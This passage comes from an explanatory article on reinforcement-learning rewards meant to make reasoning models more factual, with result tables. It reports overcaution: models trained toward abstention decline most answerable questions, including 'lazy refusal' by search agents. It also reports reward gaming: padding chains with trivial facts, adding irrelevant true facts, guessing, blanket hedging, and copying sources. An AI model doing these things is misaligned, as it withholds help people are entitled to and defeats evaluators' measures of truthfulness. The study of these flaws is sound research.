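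The researchers call this support "faithfulness", but it is attribution to a source, not a match between the chain and the process behind the answer. These are the averages over five question sets for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Training | Answers that the passage supports | Match with the expected answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Rewards for answers only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
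| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

On one set of news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in chains with right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Answer-only training, by contrast, made the answers better supported but the chains less so.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether unsupported steps do harm when the answer is right. They used GPT-5.2 to turn such steps into new questions, and the untrained model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of them. That rate overstates how often this would happen in typical cases, because the researchers generated five questions per case and kept the one that caused the most errors. But it shows that some of these steps reflect misreadings that can lead to errors in other answers.

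A model rewarded for supported steps can earn the reward by restating things that the passage plainly supports. Nie and colleagues found that their model wrote correct steps that added nothing, so they penalized sentences that repeatedly return to the same earlier sentence, using a program that compares meanings. Removing the penalty lowered the share of supported answers from 79.8% to 77.9%. Even with the penalty, a model could fill a chain with trivial facts as long as they differed from one another. Li and Ng's reward also allows this kind of padding, since every supported sentence raises the average when that average is below 1.

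### Long answers and easy facts

A biography may contain dozens of claims and has no single right answer to compare it with. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a program called VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and has a language model check each one against Google search results. If *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that the results support, their reward is

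$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. This is meant to keep the answer relevant. The weights λ and μ set the importance of the last two terms. A badly formatted response gets −1.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

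| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best factual scores wrote the least useful answers. It had learned to add general facts that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

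Because the denominator is *T* + 1, a model gains less by saying little than it would under plain precision. A single true claim earns 0.5, while nine true claims out of ten earn about 0.82. This may be why answers became more detailed even without the detail term. Chen and colleagues' main model, which produced their headline result, was trained with the precision and relevance terms but not the detail term.

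VeriScore checks only the final answer, so training doesn't penalize a false claim in the chain if the model leaves it out of the answer. Training could teach a model to guess in the chain and report only the guesses it doesn't reject. That would be good for someone who reads only the answer, but training would still reinforce text that contains false claims. The researchers didn't have people check the results, and their evaluation used the original version of VeriScore, which they had adapted for training.

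### Comparing reasoning with a direct answer

Reasoning can also change a model's right answer to a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with reasoning off and on. Reasoning changed 11.74% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong. For example, without reasoning a model correctly said that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with reasoning it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom".

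For each question, their method, MARGO, has the model make six attempts with reasoning and two without, and puts all eight in the same training group. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compares each answer with the known one. The reward is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

Suppose three of the six reasoning attempts are right. Their average reward is 0, so a right attempt is 1 point above average and a wrong one is 1 point below. If both direct answers are right, the average for all eight rises to 0.25, so a right reasoning attempt is only 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 1.25 below. Training therefore discourages reasoning more strongly when the model does better without it.

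MARGO raised average accuracy over six factual tests from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B, and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached only 23.3% and 27.9%. Accuracy on maths problems rose slightly. The method needs questions on which one mode does clearly better than the other. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-4B's average stayed at about 22.8%.

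The reward doesn't check any step, and "I don't know" earns the same −1 as a false answer. A model can therefore improve its score by guessing more often. Wang and colleagues present the gains as a reduction in hallucination, but they measured only accuracy.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

TruthRL applies the penalty rule directly. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. A language model or program compares each answer with a known one. Without search, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average over four tests, while its accuracy barely changed (32.1% to 31.0%). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers fell further, from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it lost more accuracy (22.7% to 18.6%).

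Gao and colleagues found that this reward can make a model too cautious. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to decline 83.0% of the time and cut its correct answers from 23.0% to 11.9%. They attribute this to early training, when many groups of attempts contain only errors and refusals, and the refusals always get the higher reward. Once every attempt is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning.

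Their alternative, KARL, depends on what the model can do. If at least one attempt at a question is right, both errors and refusals earn −1. If none is right, declining earns 1. Training begins with a mixture of this reward and ordinary rewards for right answers, so that the model improves its recall before it learns when to decline. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions:

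| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Rewards for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| 1, 0 or −1, as in TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The best training method depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer scores 1 point and declining scores 0, rewarding only right answers gives the highest total when the penalty is below about 0.5 points. KARL is best between about 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the simple three-way reward is best above that.

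KARL can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model that guesses correctly 20% of the time has an 83% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right. Training would then penalize the model for declining a question that it usually gets wrong.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a penalty for errors that works in theory can fail in training. Suppose a model gets 30% of its questions right, gaining 1 point for each correct answer and losing 1 for each error. It averages −0.4 points per question if it answers everything and 0 if it declines everything, so a model that stops answering appears to improve. The best policy would be to answer only the questions it can get right. But if its decisions about different questions share internal mechanisms, learning to decline hard questions also makes it decline easy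 ones. As the model answers less often, training has fewer answers with which to correct this.

They prove this for a simplified model of the decision to answer, which doesn't fully describe an ordinary language model. They also saw it happen in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model later started answering again.

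GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If the model declines to answer in seven of eight attempts and answers in one, that answer's normalised advantage is about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% confident may therefore get a model that answers whenever its confidence is above 50%.

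Che and colleagues recommend training the model to always answer and report its confidence *c*, then using software to withhold answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. During training, the confidence report earns a reward of 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a right answer earns a separate reward. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, reporting 20% confidence earns 0.84 on average, while reporting 90% earns 0.35. In their experiments, this method raised the share of questions answered, the accuracy of the answers and the quality of the confidence reports. A model could still earn a fair score by reporting its average accuracy every time, so developers have to check that its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

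Hedging creates a similar loophole in the three-way reward. Suppose a model writes "2018, but I may be wrong", and the grader counts this as right if the date is right and as declining to answer if the date is wrong. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.2 points instead of −0.6, and the model can add the same caveat to every answer without losing points.

### Looking facts up

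Retrieval gives a model a source of facts besides its memory. Software searches the web or a document collection and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The model then answers from them, often with citations. A reader can check whether the source supports the claim, which is usually easier than determining whether the claim is true.

The TruthRL experiments show that retrieval alone doesn't make a model stop guessing. These are averages over the same four tests:

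| Model | Without retrieval: right / wrong | With retrieval: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no extra training | 32.1% / 53.1% | 37.7% / 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TruthRL | 31.0% / 20.5% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no extra training | 22.7% / 61.4% | 38.6% / 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthRL | 18.6% / 12.9% | 37.6% / 14.6% |

Before TruthRL training, retrieval helped the Llama model answer correctly more often, but the model also gave slightly more wrong answers because it declined less. With TruthRL, it became more accurate and made fewer errors. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

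Models that run their own searches can also take the easy option of refusing to answer, since a refusal takes one sentence while a proper search may take many steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this tendency "lazy refusal". Its remedy is to lower the reward for refusing when the model seems able to answer the question, and to lower it further when refusals become too common across a batch of questions.

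Even with the right passage in front of it, a model may write things that the passage doesn't support. Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge this for two small reasoning models on questions about news articles:

| Model | Answer supported | Every step that matters most to the answer supported | Every sentence of the chain supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
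| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0% | 52.9% | 28.4% |

The last column is a harsh test, since one unsupported remark fails even a long chain. The middle column is more informative, and it shows that an article can support the answer without supporting the reasoning behind it. A larger DeepSeek model, with 7 billion parameters, gave supported answers 87.2% of the time. The researchers gave all these models the article. A system that finds and cites its own sources can also choose an irrelevant page or attach the wrong citation to a claim, so these figures don't measure how reliable its citations would be.

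If a test checks whether a source supports a model's claims, the model can do well by copying sentences from the source or by making only claims so safe that almost any page on the subject would support them. Copying also repeats the source's mistakes, and Wei and colleagues warn that retrieved documents can contain false statements.
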